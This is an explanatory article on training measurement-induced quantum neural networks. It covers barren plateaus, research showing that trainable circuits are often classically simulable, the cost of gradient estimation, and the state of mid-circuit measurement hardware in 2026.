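If the gradient halves with each added qubit, it is about 0.001 at ten qubits, and the machine needs roughly a million runs to distinguish it from zero. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gradient, so at 30 qubits it is about a billion billion.

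In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) explain the problem in terms of dimension. The loss compares a quantum state with the quantity the machine measures, and the dimension of the mathematical space containing both quadruples with each added qubit. Two unrelated objects in such a large space usually overlap very little, so the loss stays close to its average value almost everywhere.

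Argyle and colleagues cite research showing that a circuit can avoid barren plateaus, where gradients shrink exponentially, by measuring enough of its qubits. They warn that this may limit what the circuit can represent, and they haven't established whether their own network avoids barren plateaus.

### Trainable circuits are often simulable

In *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable* (2024), Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues tested a design that repeatedly applies gates to neighbouring qubits and then removes about half of the qubits. In one version, the machine measures the qubits it removes, and the results control gates on their neighbours. That version closely resembles the measurement-induced network.

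These networks avoid barren plateaus when their input states aren't too entangled. Bermejo and colleagues found that, with random starting angles, the networks rely almost entirely on information from measurements on a few qubits at a time. The contribution from larger groups falls exponentially with group size, so an ordinary program can ignore the larger groups and train on the rest.

Their program matched or outperformed the quantum networks on every standard dataset they tried. On a laptop, it learned to distinguish two phases of a simulated 1,024-qubit magnetic chain with more than 90% accuracy. It needed at most 20,000 measurements of the chain's quantum states for the whole experiment. They estimate that training the network on a quantum computer would take at least 5,000 to 10,000 runs per example at every step.

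The program also distinguished between pairs of MNIST digits. After training on 40 images, it correctly classified 98% to 100% of 100 test images of 0s and 1s. For 0s and 9s, it was correct on 87% to 99% of images after training on 60. The accuracy depended on how the program converted the images into quantum states.

Bermejo and colleagues call such datasets "locally easy" because measurements on a few qubits contain enough information to classify them. They didn't test all ten digits together, but their results suggest that MNIST is unlikely to show a benefit from widespread entanglement. They argue that quantum networks need harder, realistic datasets, and that ordinary data such as images probably don't require a quantum computer.

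Cerezo and colleagues reviewed widely used circuits that are proven to avoid barren plateaus and found that the relevant part of each calculation stayed in a relatively small mathematical space. A program on an ordinary computer can identify that space and simulate the circuit inside it, though this sometimes requires measurements from a quantum computer first. The circuits they reviewed include matchgate circuits and circuits whose later gates depend on earlier measurements.

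This doesn't prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate. Many of the results apply to randomly chosen angles, while training may lead to unusual ones. Cerezo and colleagues also describe an artificial exception, and note that a simulation can be too slow in practice even if the computation it requires grows manageably.

Deshpande, Hinsche and colleagues (2024) give a reason for optimism about partial measurement in *Dynamic parameterized quantum circuits*. They designed circuits with intermediate measurements that provably avoid barren plateaus yet can represent quantum circuits of any depth. Both can be true because a circuit can be easy to simulate at most settings and hard at a few. It is not yet known whether training can find settings that are both hard to simulate and useful.

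In the Maryland design, how far entanglement spreads depends on *p*. Frequent measurements keep entanglement local, which makes the network easier to simulate and may make it easier to train. Rare measurements let it spread, but gradients may then vanish. Physicists have found a sharp transition between these two behaviours in large random circuits. Argyle and colleagues saw only a gradual change in accuracy, as they expected for such a small network.

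### How many passes training would take

The digit simulation trained for 50 rounds on 5,000 images, in batches of 70. At 200 passes per update, that is about 700,000 passes. Testing 10,000 images with 200 passes each would take another two million at each value of *p*.

Training on a real quantum computer would probably take many more passes, because the hardware provides only the measurement results. The simulation also had a table of the quantum state at every measurement, which it used to calculate the REINFORCE score. A real machine can't directly estimate the probability of a particular record by repeating the pass, since a pass with dozens of results has far too many possible records.

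Argyle and colleagues say that other training methods could work with general gates, but would need many passes because the methods' estimates vary so much. One such method reruns the circuit with shifted angles. The digit network's 63 matchgates have 378 angles, and general gates would have more. Even two shifts for each of the 378 angles would mean repeated runs at 756 settings for every update.

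Mathur and colleagues list the resources needed to estimate gradients among the main limits on hardware training, along with gate errors, short-lived quantum states and limited machine time. Their solution, training early layers in simulation, could also suit the Maryland design. The team could train a matchgate version on an ordinary computer, then start from those weights when training a network with general gates. Cerezo and colleagues consider well-chosen starting points a promising way to avoid barren plateaus, though nobody has shown that this one would work.

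### Mid-circuit measurement in 2026

A machine that runs this network has to measure some qubits without disturbing the others, then choose the next gates before the unmeasured qubits lose their states. Existing hardware can do this on a small scale.

In *Rapid Cavity-Based Mid-Circuit Measurement and Feedforward in a Neutral Atom Array* (2026), Lee, Ho and colleagues used five rubidium atoms between two mirrors. The mirrors help collect light from the atom being measured, while separate laser beams protect the other atoms by shifting their energy levels. Measuring four atoms reduced the quality of the fifth atom's superposition by less than 2%. The average readout error was 0.9% for the bright state and 0.2% for the dark state.

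The team reduced the time for one measurement and response to as little as 45 microseconds, compared with more than a millisecond in most neutral-atom experiments. In one test, they prepared three identical atoms in one of three possible states and used the result from one atom to choose how to measure the next. This method identified the state 81% of the time, compared with 69% and 73% for two methods with fixed measurements.

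These tests included the feedback that the Maryland design needs, but not its entangling gates. The apparatus also measures atoms one at a time, so if the digit network had 64 such atoms and measured half of them after each layer, the measurements would take about 2 milliseconds per layer, including the time to switch between atoms.

Helios is closer to the required size. Vicinanza reports that it has 98 barium ions, any two of which can interact, and software that makes decisions while a program runs. Helios's average error is about 0.0025% per single-qubit gate and 0.079% per two-qubit gate.

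At that rate, about 5% of passes through the two-layer digit network would contain a two-qubit gate error if each of its 63 gates took one hardware gate. With 64 layers, about 80% would. A general gate can require several hardware gates, and measurements add errors too, so a deep network would be considerably noisier.

Quantinuum gave Argyle and colleagues access to its hardware for preliminary tests of the main ideas. In their March 2026 paper, they say they didn't have access to a machine that could run the fully general network.
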